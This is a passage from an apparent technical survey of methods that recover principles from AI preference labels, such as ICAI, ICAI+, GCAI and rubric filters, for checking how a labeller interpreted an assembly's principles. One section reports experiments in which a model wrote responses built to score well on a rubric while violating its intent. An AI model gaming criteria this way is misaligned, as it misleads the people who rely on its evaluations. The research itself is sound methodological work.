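The choice of prompt had a large effect on one dataset, the reversed one, where results fell by 22 points with a single neutral prompt. But those results varied widely between runs, and the model was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was already old at the time. A single prompt may well work better with current models.

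### ICAI+: rejecting early and rewriting

Clifford and colleagues found that ordinary ICAI often proposes principles that are either so narrow that they almost never apply or so broad that they leave the real decision to whoever applies them. One principle from their runs prefers responses with "more specific hashtags". Their refinement, ICAI+, changes only how the method discovers principles:

1. It sets aside a calibration subset of 100 labelled items from the training data.
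2. The discoverer proposes candidates as before, and the annotator applies each one to the calibration items.
3. ICAI+ drops a candidate as soon as it looks bad. In most of the set-ups, this means coverage below 2% after 50 items, or accuracy below 55% once the candidate has applied to more than four.
4. If a candidate's accuracy lies between 55% and 65%, the discoverer receives a few items where it succeeded and a few where it failed, and rewrites it to be more general and less ambiguous. The new version goes back into the pool for testing.
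5. The process repeats until 50 principles have survived.

ICAI+ shifts effort from testing to discovery. It needed about 2,000 model calls per run for discovery and 5,000 for annotation, compared with about 100 and 10,000 for ordinary ICAI.

Rewriting is the most interesting part for a consistency check, because it lets the discoverer compare items. In ordinary ICAI, the discoverer is given one item at a time, so it has little chance of finding exceptions to a principle. Many of the refined principles contain an "unless" or an "except when". In the invented example, "uses simpler words" is right on 88 of 140 items, or 63%, so it falls in the range for rewriting. If most of the failures are items where the other response had better references, the discoverer might add "unless the other response is better sourced", which would accurately describe how the labeller ranked the two principles.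 If the failures included the chest-pain item, the discoverer might even add an exception for responses that discourage people from seeing a doctor, and part of the invented override would then appear in the recovered list.

But a rewrite based on a handful of failures can just as easily add a false exception to fit a few mistaken labels. The candidate about references is right 80% of the time, so ICAI+ would accept it unchanged and fail to detect any override among its failures.

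Early rejection can also discard good candidates. A candidate that is right 70% of the time has a 16% chance of getting at most two of its first five applicable items right, and ICAI+ would then discard it. It can also fail at any later point. Losing it matters little when many similar candidates are waiting, but a principle that rarely applies may have no similar candidate to replace it.

Clifford and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing the final list. One ranks principles individually, as ICAI does. The other starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds whichever principle most improves the accuracy of a majority vote on the training labels. Both kinds of list rebuilt new labels about equally well, but the individual ranking tended to pick near-duplicates, while the step-by-step method picked principles that corrected each other's errors. The step-by-step method therefore seems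 clearly better for a check that compares lists of principles.

ICAI+ improved average reconstruction by only about one percentage point with a model as executor. Its more specific principles are a better reason to use it here, because a reader can more easily tell whether they match the assembly's.

### Debating the reasons for a choice

When several principles bear on an item, one quick explanation is likely to miss some of them. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects competing explanations for each choice from a debate between personas played by a language model. The method derives principles from the debates and uses them in two kinds of judge, a language model and a decision tree. On two datasets of preferences about creative work, it predicted people's choices better on average than earlier principle-based methods. Language models also preferred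 the constitutions it produced.

On the chest-pain item, one persona might argue that Response B won because it was cautious, and another that it won because it had no link. Both explanations would then be tested. A decision tree also suits an override because, as Clifford and colleagues point out, a small tree can represent a strict priority order.

A debate can produce good reasons for a label even if the labeller had none. If a labeller picked the longer response each time, the personas would still give thoughtful reasons for every choice. Improved prediction is some evidence against this worry, but favourable ratings of the resulting constitutions from models are not, because a list can get a high rating without being closer to what the labeller did. Debate therefore seems best suited to items where several principles plausibly conflict, followed by a strict test against the labels. Grounded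 Constitutional AI, the method of Bell and colleagues, instead uses reasons that people have stated, which aren't available to a check that has only the labels.

### Finding the differences before looking at the labels

All the methods so far begin by asking a model why one response won. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead first finds how the responses differ and uses the labels only at the end.

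They convert both responses to embeddings, subtract one from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features out of a larger set. Theirs has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair of responses. A positive feature value means that Response A shows the feature more strongly, and a negative value means that Response B does.

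At this point a feature is only a number, so the second step is to describe it in words. A language model describes what separates the responses in five pairs with high values, for example "uses emojis". Another model then picks which response fits the description better in each of 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if these answers correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed.

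The third step brings in the labels through a logistic regression:

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

Here y is 1 if Response A won, zⱼ is the value of feature *j*, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ converts any number into a probability. The coefficient βⱼ measures how strongly feature *j* is associated with winning when length is held constant. If the more cautious responses in the invented set are also longer, controlling for length could help separate the effect of caution from a preference for detail.

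Since the first two steps don't use labels, a checker can run them before anyone has labelled anything, to see what the items can test. Movva and colleagues give an example with two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, in which people received the same instruction to have conversations about values. The PRISM responses came from 21 different models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. The Community Alignment responses came from one model that had been asked for diverse values, and they differed in content, such as whether they discussed the environment or social justice. Labels on the first dataset can't reveal much about preferences that only the second one tests. If none of the features in the invented set concerned medical attention, that would be a warning that the items may not test preferences about it, although with only 32 features a rare difference might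 not get a feature.

People's own explanations also give the method some support. Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose a response, and the method did not use what they wrote. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the features active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features drawn at random. The features therefore capture something about people's reasons, but a single match is weak evidence because a third of explanations match by chance.

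Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as ICAI. ICAI missed a large preference that their method found on Chatbot Arena, where responses that refused a request were 31 percentage points less likely to win, often when the request was harmful.

Even a strong and well-described feature may not be a principle. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the result. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, sustainability seemed to have lost because it was irrelevant to the prompts, so "avoid mentioning sustainability" would fit the labels but misstate what people wanted.

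The main obstacle for the invented assembly is that 200 items are probably far too few to train the network well. The embeddings are also unlikely to capture whether a response is correct, so Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers, which many health questions have. The method suits a check with thousands of labels, or an early look at a large pool from which somebody will choose items. For 200 labels, ICAI or ICAI+ is more practical.

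### Rubrics that have to reproduce the label

Another group of methods produces rubrics (criteria for judging responses), usually to train reward models. OpenRubrics, CDRRM and Auto-Rubric have a model write rubrics from labelled pairs, then keep only those with which a judge reproduces the original label.

This filter is a small label round trip, often run on one item at a time, that screens training data. A rubric that points to the wrong response would mistrain a reward model, so it makes sense to discard it.

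Passing the filter is much weaker evidence about an interpretation. On the chest-pain item, a judge given "prefer the response with longer sentences" picks B just as reliably as one given "prefer the response that urges an examination". A rubric unrelated to the choice still passes half the time if the judge guesses. Requiring three correct independent guesses would reduce that to one in eight, but repetition doesn't remove a rubric that gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Once the filter has run, every surviving rubric reproduces its label by construction, so a perfect score on those items gives a checker no information.

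The rejected cases are more useful. If the discoverer tries ten rubrics for an item and none reproduces the label, the labeller may have made a mistake, applied an unusual reading, or followed an exception. A training pipeline can discard these items, but a consistency check should list each one for someone to review, because a misreading of the doctor principle could be among them.

ICAI's testing step is related but more demanding because it tests each principle on all the items. "Longer sentences" would have to keep predicting the winner across the whole set.

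### What to fix before running the check

Each of these methods has settings that change the resulting list. A checker who knows the assembly's text will be tempted, perhaps without noticing, to adjust them until the list looks right. The checker should therefore write down the main choices before anyone runs the discoverer.

The recovered list should contain more principles than the assembly adopted. Findeis and colleagues varied the list length n on the data with arbitrary tastes, which they had built from three principles. Agreement was 52% with one recovered principle, 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. A list of three was too short to recover all three principles, presumably because duplicates and near misses took some of the places. Clifford and colleagues used 30, and on Chatbot Arena longer lists did worse because weak principles began to outvote good ones. A long list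 is also more likely to match the assembly's text by chance. For the four invented principles, ten seems a reasonable limit.

The generation prompts affect what kind of principle can appear. "Never talk a person out of seeing a doctor (overrides the rest)" is hard to express in ten words beginning "Select the response that". For individual Chatbot Arena users, Findeis and colleagues switched to a prompt that asked for specific rules in the form "select x over y if z", which leaves more room for conditions. A checker can reasonably use either prompt, but should choose by trying both on practice data about another subject. Mentioning health advice, references or caution in the prompt would give away part of the answer.

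The relevance threshold should also be set at the start. The default of 10% requires a principle to apply to at least 20 of the 200 invented items. The doctor principle applies to fewer, so it is excluded whatever the labeller did. The ICAI+ settings of 2% to 4% require only 4 to 8 items. A low threshold is fine if it is chosen at the start, but lowering it after noticing that the doctor principle is missing means using the assembly's text to improve the match.

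Some items should stay out of discovery, because a list can fit the labels that produced it and fail on others. In the experiments by Clifford and colleagues, a majority vote over ordinary ICAI principles did almost nine points better on training labels than on new ones. Holding back 60 of the 200 invented items would leave 140 for discovery, but a random 60 would have an 11% chance of including none of the six doctor items. The person who splits the set knows which items were written to test a particular principle, and can divide those between the two parts without telling the discoverer.

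Finally, the discoverer must not have access to the assembly's text. Keeping the text out of the prompt is not enough, because the labeller's written reading may paraphrase it, and so may a person who tidies up the recovered principles. If the assembly published its principles before the developers trained the discoverer, the model's training data may include them, and items that name the assembly or its country could lead the model to reproduce them. It would be safer to remove such details from the items and to use a different model from the one that wrote the labels, since a model may recognise patterns in its own judgments.

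A discoverer can guess some of the text without having seen it. Findeis and colleagues tested a method that writes principles for each pair of responses without seeing any labels. It chose correctly on every item in the dataset built on truthfulness, helpfulness and politeness, and wrongly on every item once they reversed the labels. Similarly, a model asked what makes a good health answer would very likely mention sources and plain language without seeing any labels. Recovering those two principles is therefore weaker evidence about the labeller than recovering one that a model wouldn't have suggested anyway.

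## What the recovery step loses and what it invents

Preference labels record which response won but not why, and different reasons often lead to the same choice. The recovered list of principles can therefore leave out some that the labeller applied and include others that the labeller never considered. Either error can look like a misreading of the assembly's text or hide a real one.

### Many lists fit the same labels

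Bell and colleagues give an example from HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which annotators compared two responses and wrote down their reasons. A user types a nonsense sentence, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In the first response, the assistant apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. The annotator preferred the second, longer response, in which the assistant explains which two words it doesn't understand and asks for more context.

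The annotator preferred the second response because of tone, writing that the first was a little snarky and that asking for English seemed dismissive. Anyone who saw only the label would probably guess that the second won because it was more detailed. The principle "select the more detailed response" would fit the label but misstate the preference.

Testing both candidates on other items helps only if tone and detail favour different responses on some of them. The same goes for the invented doctor principle. "Urge the user to see a doctor" and "don't reassure the user out of seeing a doctor" pick the same winner whenever one response urges a visit and the other reassures. They can pick different winners when neither response reassures the user but only one recommends a visit. If none of the six doctor items is like that, both candidates fit perfectly, and adding more items of the same kind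 wouldn't distinguish them. This hardly matters for predicting labels, but it matters a lot for checking interpretation, because two readings of a principle often differ in just this way.

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a principle's match with the labels is only a correlation and doesn't show that the annotators used the principle. The ICAI software displays a warning about misinterpretation whenever it generates a constitution. A constitution is a lossy compression of the labels, so some labels can't be rebuilt from any short list of principles. Several constitutions can also be equally good, an example of what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, which occurs in many kinds of machine learning.

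Clifford and colleagues report that, in practice too, different ways of discovering principles can produce lists that rebuild the labels equally well but differ substantially in content. So if a checker runs the discoverer ten times and keeps the list closest to the assembly's text, the match will partly reflect that selection. It would be better to report how often each principle appears across all the runs. When Findeis and colleagues ran ICAI six times on AlpacaEval, three of the six constitutions contained a principle favouring verbose or redundant responses, so a single run could easily have missed it.

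### How a rare principle disappears

The assembly gave the invented doctor principle priority over the other three, but ICAI's default 10% filter deletes it because the principle applies to only 6 of the 200 items.

The loss barely affects the score. Suppose the doctor principle overrides the other principles on all six labels, as it does on the chest-pain item. A recovered list without this principle, the assembly's most important, will get those six wrong but can still reproduce the other 194, which is 97% of the labels.

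More generally, if a principle changes the outcome on a share *d* of the items, leaving it out lowers accuracy by at most *d*. The 10% filter therefore keeps the loss from each deletion below ten percentage points, which is reasonable if the aim is to summarise the labels. But a deleted principle may still matter a great deal to the people who wrote it.

The filter can also make a faithful labeller and an unfaithful one look alike, because both could easily end up with the same recovered list. A labeller who thinks the doctor principle forbids only open discouragement will label at most six items differently from a faithful one. Changing six labels moves a candidate's score (correct minus incorrect votes) by at most 12 points, so it can only reorder candidates whose scores were already close.

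Lowering the threshold keeps the doctor principle but also lets in others that fit the labels by chance. The discoverer wrote each candidate to explain some item, so the candidate fits that one by design. If it applies to five more items and has nothing to do with why their winners won, it still has a 1 in 32 chance of fitting all five. Out of 100 such candidates, about three would fit every item they apply to. A checker can't tell these three from the doctor principle by their accuracy, although many such candidates will look silly to a person.

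Results from Findeis and colleagues suggest that such small counts can mislead. They tested the principle of selecting the response that "does not consider personal preferences" on three datasets. It was right every time on AlpacaEval, where it applied to only about three pairs, but on only 42.4% of about 87 pairs on Chatbot Arena and 50.5% of about 500 on PRISM. The datasets may reflect different tastes, but chance is a simpler explanation for the perfect score.

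So a lower threshold also requires more items written to test the rare principle. With 30 relevant items, an unrelated candidate would almost never have a perfect record. Findeis and colleagues recommend using larger datasets, generating more candidates per item, and looking beyond the top of the list for principles that predict a particular subset well. They have in mind social and cultural biases, which often affect only a small part of a dataset, but the advice applies equally to a rarely used safety principle.

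### Surface features that travel with a principle

In the invented table of candidates, "is more detailed" matched the label on 114 of the 190 items it applied to, but the labeller may not have cared about detail at all.

Suppose the better-sourced response is also the more detailed one on 90 of the 120 items that fall under "cite sources". The labels follow sources on 80% of those items. If the two proportions are independent, the more detailed response wins on

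0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%

of them, or 78 items. On the other 70 items, detail does no better than a coin toss and is right on 35. The total is 113, almost exactly the number in the table, and it comes entirely from the labeller's attention to sources.

The checker should examine the 30 items where the better-sourced response is the less detailed one. About 24 of those labels will favour the better-sourced response if the labeller cares about sources, and most will favour the more detailed response if the labeller cares about detail. If a set has only two or three such items, the checker can't tell from the labels which of the two the labeller cares about, and should write more such items before running the discoverer.

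Findeis and colleagues looked for patterns of this kind in real data. They generated 400 candidate principles and tested them on 1,000 pairs, then tested those that might reflect a bias on more than 13,000 pairs. The table paraphrases four of them and gives the percentage of applicable pairs on which each principle predicted the winner, with its coverage in brackets.

| Principle: prefer the response that... | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval |
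|---|---|---|---|
| is too long | 57.7 (96.9) | 57.1 (97.1) | 52.2 (80.4) |
| uses a numbered list | 71.6 (17.7) | 62.3 (45.5) | 73.4 (12.2) |
| includes redundant material | 35.1 (3.0) | 39.7 (12.8) | 44.7 (7.3) |
| puts staying neutral ahead of informing the user | 58.0 (46.2) | 40.8 (10.2) | 50.0 (2.2) |

The preference in the first row was probably for something that longer responses more often contain, rather than for excess length itself, since responses with redundant information tended to lose (third row). The discoverer's wording, taken literally, turned this into a liking for responses that go on too long, so the principle is partly invented even though the pattern in the labels is real.

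ICAI's ranking favours this kind of candidate. On PRISM, the rule about numbered lists is right much more often, when it applies, than the rule about length. But the length rule applies to nearly every pair, so its net score is about twice as high. A principle that correctly describes part of the data can therefore lose its place to one that applies almost everywhere but is right only slightly more often than it is wrong.

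Length may also distinguish the responses in many pairs without predicting the winner. Roy, Pujari and colleagues, who work on artificial general intelligence at Amazon, address this in *PReMISE* (2026), a method for discovering and auditing rubrics. Their first version ranked criteria partly by how often they distinguished two responses. They then added a filter that keeps a criterion only if the preferred response scores higher on it often enough. This raised the accuracy of models using the criteria from 65.0% to 68.6%. The filter removes features that don't predict which response is preferred. It would not remove a feature such as detail in the invented set, which predicts the preferred response without being the reason for the preference.

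### Principles that never separate two responses

A principle can also be missing from the labels because the models that wrote the responses already follow it. Bell and colleagues quote a person who wanted an assistant that never shows "vile or unethical responses". Most current models rarely produce such responses, so annotators seldom have one to reject, and the labels don't record the preference, however strongly the person holds it.

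If this happened with the invented doctor principle, the discoverer would find nothing even though the labeller had applied it perfectly. So a principle's absence from the recovered list is weak evidence that the labeller ignored it. Findeis and colleagues similarly warn about bias, saying that a constitution without harmful principles shouldn't be taken as a sign of harmless data. Using responses from older or deliberately flawed models would help, since some of those responses would break the principle.

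They also point out that a constitution is hard to test on a model that already shares the annotators' preferences, because even a good constitution can't raise the model's agreement with them by much.

Some priorities may not show up in single comparisons, however many are collected. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proves that no number of local pairwise comparisons can identify the weight a person gives to a class of priorities it calls perfectly inseparable. For partly inseparable priorities, the comparisons may contain the information needed to identify the weight, but a method that assumes separability will misinterpret it.

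"Treat disputed questions fairly" may be a principle of this kind. If the invented assembly meant that the assistant should be equally critical of both sides over many conversations, a labeller can't judge this from two answers to one prompt. An answer that is hard on one side could be fair or unfair, depending on how the assistant answers a similar question about the other side. An item would have to show the answers to both questions together.

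### Criteria too generic to be informative

A discoverer can also produce principles too general to be informative about the labels they came from. Roy and colleagues tested for this by checking whether a criterion applies more often to prompts from its source dataset than to prompts from elsewhere.

Roy and colleagues ran ICAI on UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset, and got four criteria. On average, a criterion applied to 63.0% of prompts from UltraFeedback and 67.6% of prompts from a different dataset. The criteria fitted the other dataset slightly better, and the researchers conclude that they were too generic to distinguish their source. Criteria from the researchers' own method applied to 57.7% of prompts from their source dataset and 50.2% of prompts from outside it.

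The ICAI result is more worrying when compared with that of AgentEval, which writes criteria from a description of the task and doesn't use preferences. AgentEval showed nearly the same pattern, with 82.4% on the task its criteria were written for and 88.3% on other tasks. On this measure, ICAI's criteria looked like something a model could have written without any labels.

This evidence is limited, though. It comes from four criteria on one dataset, so a single odd criterion could account for the whole gap, and Roy and colleagues were comparing ICAI with their own method. A recovered principle that applies everywhere may also be correct, since an assembly may want a principle such as "use plain language" to apply to all sorts of prompts.

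The more serious problem is vagueness. In an example from Roy and colleagues, a judge whose rubric asks for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give a high score to a fluent answer that promises a 60-day return window when the shop's policy allows 30 days. They measured this weakness by having one model write responses designed to score well on a criterion while violating its intent, and another model check whether they did. Averaged over four datasets, 51.7% of attempts against ICAI's criteria succeeded, the highest rate of the six methods they compared. The exact figure is uncertain because the checking model agreed only moderately well with people. Most human annotators saw the response as genuine in 27% of the cases it flagged as exploits.

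Despite this, models using ICAI's criteria predicted 67.5% of preferences, compared with 68.7% for the best method. A vague list barely hurts prediction, probably because the model fills the gaps with its own judgment. But it is harder to compare with an assembly's text, since "be helpful and clear" is compatible with almost any interpretation.

Even a better method of this type may be wrong for the doctor principle. Roy and colleagues explicitly exclude rubrics for objectives that should override preferences, such as safety floors and hard policy constraints.

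### Recovering principles from written reasons

The main remedy is to give the discoverer the annotators' reasons as well as their choices. Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), the method of Bell and colleagues, does this for half of its principles.

A language model first turns each written reason into one or more general principles. For the nonsense prompt, this would lead to something about an open and considerate tone, without any guessing about detail. GCAI then groups similar candidates. ICAI fixes the number of groups in advance, while GCAI fixes how similar two candidates must be to share one, so an unusual principle is less likely to end up in a group of unrelated ones. A model summarises the five candidates nearest the centre of each group, and another model tests the summaries against the labels. The score is

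correct votes / (relevant votes + 9)

where the 9 penalises principles that rarely apply. In the invented example, the doctor principle would score 6/15, or 40%, and "uses simpler words" would score 88/149, or 59%. But Bell and colleagues chose 9 to suit the size of their dataset, and a smaller set would justify a smaller number. With 3 in its place, the doctor principle would score 67% and overtake plain language at 62%. Using a proportion instead of a net count gives a rare principle a real chance, although someone still has to choose the constant.

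The other half of the list comes from PRISM. Before talking to any model, its participants described the values they wanted AI to follow. These statements have no labels, so GCAI ranks them by how similar the statements in each group are, which is a rough proxy for consensus.

Bell and colleagues added this second source because when people explain particular choices, they leave out much of what they say they want in general. Bell and colleagues counted keywords for six themes in the two datasets. The figures are the percentages of records that mention each theme.

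| Theme | HelpSteer2 reasons | PRISM value statements |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2 | 8.3 |
| Ethics | 1.8 | 9.1 |
| Factual accuracy | 25.1 | 33.1 |
| Safety | 2.5 | 10.7 |
| Fairness | 0.7 | 11.5 |
| Tone | 3.6 | 25.5 |

Fairness came up about 16 times as often in the value statements as in the explanations of choices, and safety about four times as often. Part of the gap must come from the question, because someone explaining a choice between two answers has little reason to mention fairness unless one answer was unfair. The two groups of people were also different, and counting keywords is a crude measure.

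The comparison still suggests that the list recovered from a principle round trip will probably contain too much about directness and too little about safety and fairness, even if the labeller understood the assembly perfectly. This is because an assembly writes general statements, much like the PRISM participants, while the discoverer works from particular choices, like those in HelpSteer2. A checker who didn't expect this could easily blame the labeller for the mismatch.

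### The survey comparing GCAI with ICAI

Bell and colleagues recruited 101 people online, 51 of whom compared ten-principle GCAI and ICAI constitutions made from the same HelpSteer2 data. For their own use, 41 preferred the GCAI constitution and 10 the ICAI one. For governing AI across the US population, 40 preferred GCAI and 10 ICAI, with one tie. On moral grounding, 43 rated GCAI higher and 2 rated ICAI higher, with 6 ties. Excluding ties, participants also favored GCAI in 74% of comparisons on coherence and 71% on likely consensus.

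Four of the ten principles on the ICAI list call for detail or elaboration, and none mentions harm or bias. The GCAI list has one principle about detailed instructions, but also one against false or harmful information and one about acting impartially.

The other 50 participants rated principles individually and showed no significant preference between the two sources. The largest difference, on fairness, favoured ICAI. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution by more than the sum of its principles. That seems right, since each principle in a list about style is unobjectionable on its own, and a reader has to see the whole list to notice what is missing.

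The missing principles probably affected behaviour too. Bell and colleagues trained the same small model on each constitution and gave both versions 100 prompts designed to elicit harmful content. They judged that 37% of the ICAI model's responses contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 11% of the GCAI model's. The two models did about equally well on standard tests of knowledge and social bias, so those tests would not have revealed the difference.

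However, the survey has two weaknesses as evidence for checking interpretation. Half of the GCAI list came from value statements that ICAI never received, and participants who preferred GCAI often mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, which are common themes in those statements, so the survey can't show how much the written reasons contributed. It also measured only which list people liked. A labeller who misread the assembly might have applied worse principles than the ones people like, and the more accurate list would then be the less popular one. Bell and colleagues believe that reasons bring the list closer to the principles annotators used, and the nonsense prompt is a good argument for this, but they didn't test it on labels with known principles.

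### When the reasons are wrong

Written reasons may be incomplete. A labeller who prefers Response B on the chest-pain item because it urges an examination may write only "more thorough", which raises the problem of detail again. People working through 200 items will write less as they go on, and may leave out considerations that seem obvious to them.

Labellers may also make up their reasons after choosing. A labeller might pick the longer response by habit, then give a respectable reason, such as that it "takes the symptom seriously". A model that writes its reason after choosing can do the same. The recovered list would then resemble the assembly's text more closely than the labels justify, which is worse for a check than an obvious mismatch.

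Asking labellers for their reason before they choose may help a little. A stronger test is to edit an item so that the stated reason no longer applies, then have the labeller judge it again without seeing the first label. If Response B no longer urges an examination but is just as long, and the labeller still chooses it, caution was probably not the main reason.

Reasons create a further problem when the labeller can see the assembly's text. A labeller who writes "B wins under the doctor principle" passes the original wording to the discoverer, which only needs to copy it. The principle round trip will then show a match regardless of what the labeller thought the wording meant. This is another reason to run the discoverer on the labels alone first.

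The reasons may be most useful for the few items under a rare principle, where the labels provide little information. For example, the labeller might choose Response A for the chest-pain item and write "the doctor principle doesn't apply, because A never tells the user not to go". That sentence shows the narrow reading directly, and a person can find it by reading six explanations, without using a discoverer.

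## Comparing rebuilt labels with the original labels

The label round trip ends with a count of matches. If yᵢ is the original label of item *i* and ŷᵢ is the rebuilt one, reconstruction accuracy on *n* items is

RA = (number of items where ŷᵢ = yᵢ) / n

The count should use only items the discoverer never saw. For simplicity, the calculations below treat all 200 invented items as held out.

### What the model would have chosen anyway

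Suppose the executor rebuilds 194 of the 200 invented labels, or 97%. It might have matched most of them without the recovered list, because language models already tend to favour answers that cite sources and are easy to read. The checker can test this by running the same model on the same items with no principles in the prompt, asking only which response is better. If this baseline matches 170 labels, the recovered list adds 24 matches out of a possible 30.

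With accuracy *a* and baseline *b*, the share of the remaining labels that the list accounts for is

(a − b) / (1 − b) = (0.97 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) = 80%

If the checker used guessing as the baseline, the same list would seem to account for 94 of 100 labels, but the model could have got most of those right without the list.

The list can produce a net gain of 24 and still fail on the items that matter most. Suppose the recovered list lacks the doctor principle, and the model without the list prefers the cautious response on all six doctor items. When prompted to follow the list, it instead picks the better-sourced and plainer response on each of them. The list then corrects all 30 of the model's errors but adds six new ones, which also gives 194. So the checker should compare the two sets of answers item by item and read the items on which the list made the answer worse.

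The baseline also helps to show whether the executor is using the list at all. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark for which clinicians wrote the scoring criteria. They had a model reverse the meaning of the criteria but kept the responses the same, so a judge that applied the criteria should have reversed its verdicts. Their judge did so for only 16.8% of the responses from one model and 32.2% of those from another. The judge was a small, older model, so a leading model would probably do better, and some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty. But even an executor that ignored its principles would match 85% of the invented labels, and someone who didn't know the baseline might attribute that agreement to the list.

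### Sampling error and information

Two hundred items is a small sample. If a list is right on 65% of them, the 95% interval is

0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 0.65 ± 0.066

or about 58% to 72%. With 60 held-out items, it would be about 12 points either way. A list that scores 67% on 200 items may therefore be no better than one that scores 63%. The formula is unreliable close to 100%. For 194 out of 200, a more suitable one, the Wilson interval, gives about 94% to 99%.

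The comparison with the baseline can be more precise than this, because both runs use the same items and the checker can ignore items where the answers agree. In the example where the list corrects 30 errors and adds six, the answers differ on 36 items. If the list were equally likely to help or hurt on each of these items, a split at least this uneven would occur less than one time in 10,000.

Percentages also understate the difference between 65% and 97%. If half of the original labels are A and half are B, each label carries one bit of information. A rebuilt label that is right with probability *a* then supplies

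1 − h(a) bits, where h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

The function h is the binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty that remains. The information per label ranges from zero for a coin toss to one bit for a perfect copy. It is about 0.07 bits at 65% accuracy and about 0.81 at 97%, roughly twelve times as much. Over 200 labels, the weaker list provides about 13 bits, less than the 16 normally used to store two letters of plain text. The invented baseline of 85% provides about 0.39 bits per label, roughly half as much as the recovered list.

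The formula assumes that the labels are balanced and that errors are equally likely in both directions. If Response A won 80% of the items, an executor that always answered A would score 80% and supply no information. Shuffling which response comes first can correct this, as can including every item in both orders, which Clifford and colleagues do.

The formula also gives the same result for 27% as for 73%. A model that is right only 27% of the time is still informative, because reversing its answers makes it right 73% of the time. This matters for the first experiments on ICAI.

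### The first experiments

Findeis and colleagues measured how well a model rebuilt labels with and without a recovered list of principles. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo on their three synthetic datasets of 30 pairs each, and GPT-4o on AlpacaEval. Both models are now old, so the results are more useful for understanding the measure than for estimating how well the method would work today.

On the synthetic data, they tested each list on the pairs it came from. On AlpacaEval, they used 65 pairs for discovery and another 65 for testing, once with the labels chosen by a majority of four annotators and once with every label flipped. They then repeated the flipped test with 324 pairs for discovery and 324 for testing. The figures are percentages of labels matched, averaged over six runs.

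| Data | No principles | Recovered list |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | 100.0 | 92.2 |
| The same, reversed | 0.0 | 84.4 |
| AlpacaEval, original labels | 72.6 | 68.5 |
| AlpacaEval, flipped labels | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| AlpacaEval, flipped, larger set | 33.8 | 61.5 |

When the original labels already agreed with GPT-4o's default preferences, the labels it rebuilt with the recovered list matched them slightly less often than those it produced without the list. Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o probably focused on the short list even where its own judgment would have been more nuanced. The same could happen with the invented assembly, because most of its principles already fit a model's default preferences.

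On the flipped labels, the list of principles raises agreement from 27% to 66%, so GPT-4o could evidently follow a list that went against its own preferences. But reversing the answers of the baseline, the model without principles, matches 72.3% of the flipped labels, more than the list does. The baseline's answers provide about 0.16 bits of information per label, compared with about 0.08 for the answers given with the list. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few principles opposed to a model's preferences can put it into an "opposite persona", so that it also reverses its choices on items that the principles don't cover. If so, the list works partly as a general instruction to be contrary, and the 66% overstates the effect of the individual principles.

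Agreement with the labels depended heavily on the executor. Using GPT-4o's lists, GPT-3.5-Turbo matched 39.5% of the flipped labels, barely above its baseline of 35.9%. In a separate test with the most successful list, GPT-4o matched 70.0%, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku matched 58.9% and 59.7%.

Findeis and colleagues also tested lists of principles on other people's labels. They chose two Chatbot Arena users with different preferences, and two groups of PRISM participants from different regions. For each pair, they recovered a list from each set of labels and tested it on both sets.

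| Labels from | Own list | No principles | The other's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A (12 labels) | 93.1 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| User B (9 labels) | 94.4 | 88.9 | 79.6 |
| Group A (30 labels) | 77.2 | 58.3 | 50.0 |
| Group B (80 labels) | 61.5 | 57.1 | 37.9 |

The lists transferred poorly, with Group A's list lowering accuracy on Group B's labels by 19 points. This suggests that the executor was using its list, since an executor that ignored it would score the same with either one. A checker can run the same control by giving the executor a list from a different set of labels and seeing whether accuracy falls.

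The gains are less impressive. For the two users, a personal list matched about one extra label at most, and nobody held back any labels for testing. The groups' labels were also specially selected. In every Group A pair, the winning response came from the same model, Mistral-7b, so a list that described that model's style would have done well whatever the participants' reasons were. The lists for Group A tended to favor concise answers, while those for Group B often favored more detailed descriptions.

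### One list, five executors

Clifford and colleagues, whose paper dates from June 2026, provide the fullest current evidence. They ran the label round trip in 18 set-ups, combining AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena with six models:

- GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini
- GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano
- Gemini 2.5 Flash
- DeepSeek v3.1 Chat

None of these models is among today's strongest. In each set-up, the same model was the discoverer and annotator, and also the executor when the test required a language model. The lists contained 30 principles. The researchers held out 128 items from AlpacaEval and 400 from each of the other datasets for testing.

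The comparison covers five ways of applying each list of principles. In the first, a language model reads the whole list and chooses a response. A majority vote counts the annotator's votes on the separate principles. A priority vote follows the applicable principle that was most accurate on the training labels. A decision tree learns a sequence of questions about the votes, and LightGBM, a standard machine-learning tool, combines many small trees. The table gives average accuracy on new labels, in percent.

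| Executor | ICAI principles | ICAI+ principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| Priority vote | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| LightGBM | 61.3 | 64.6 |
| Decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 |

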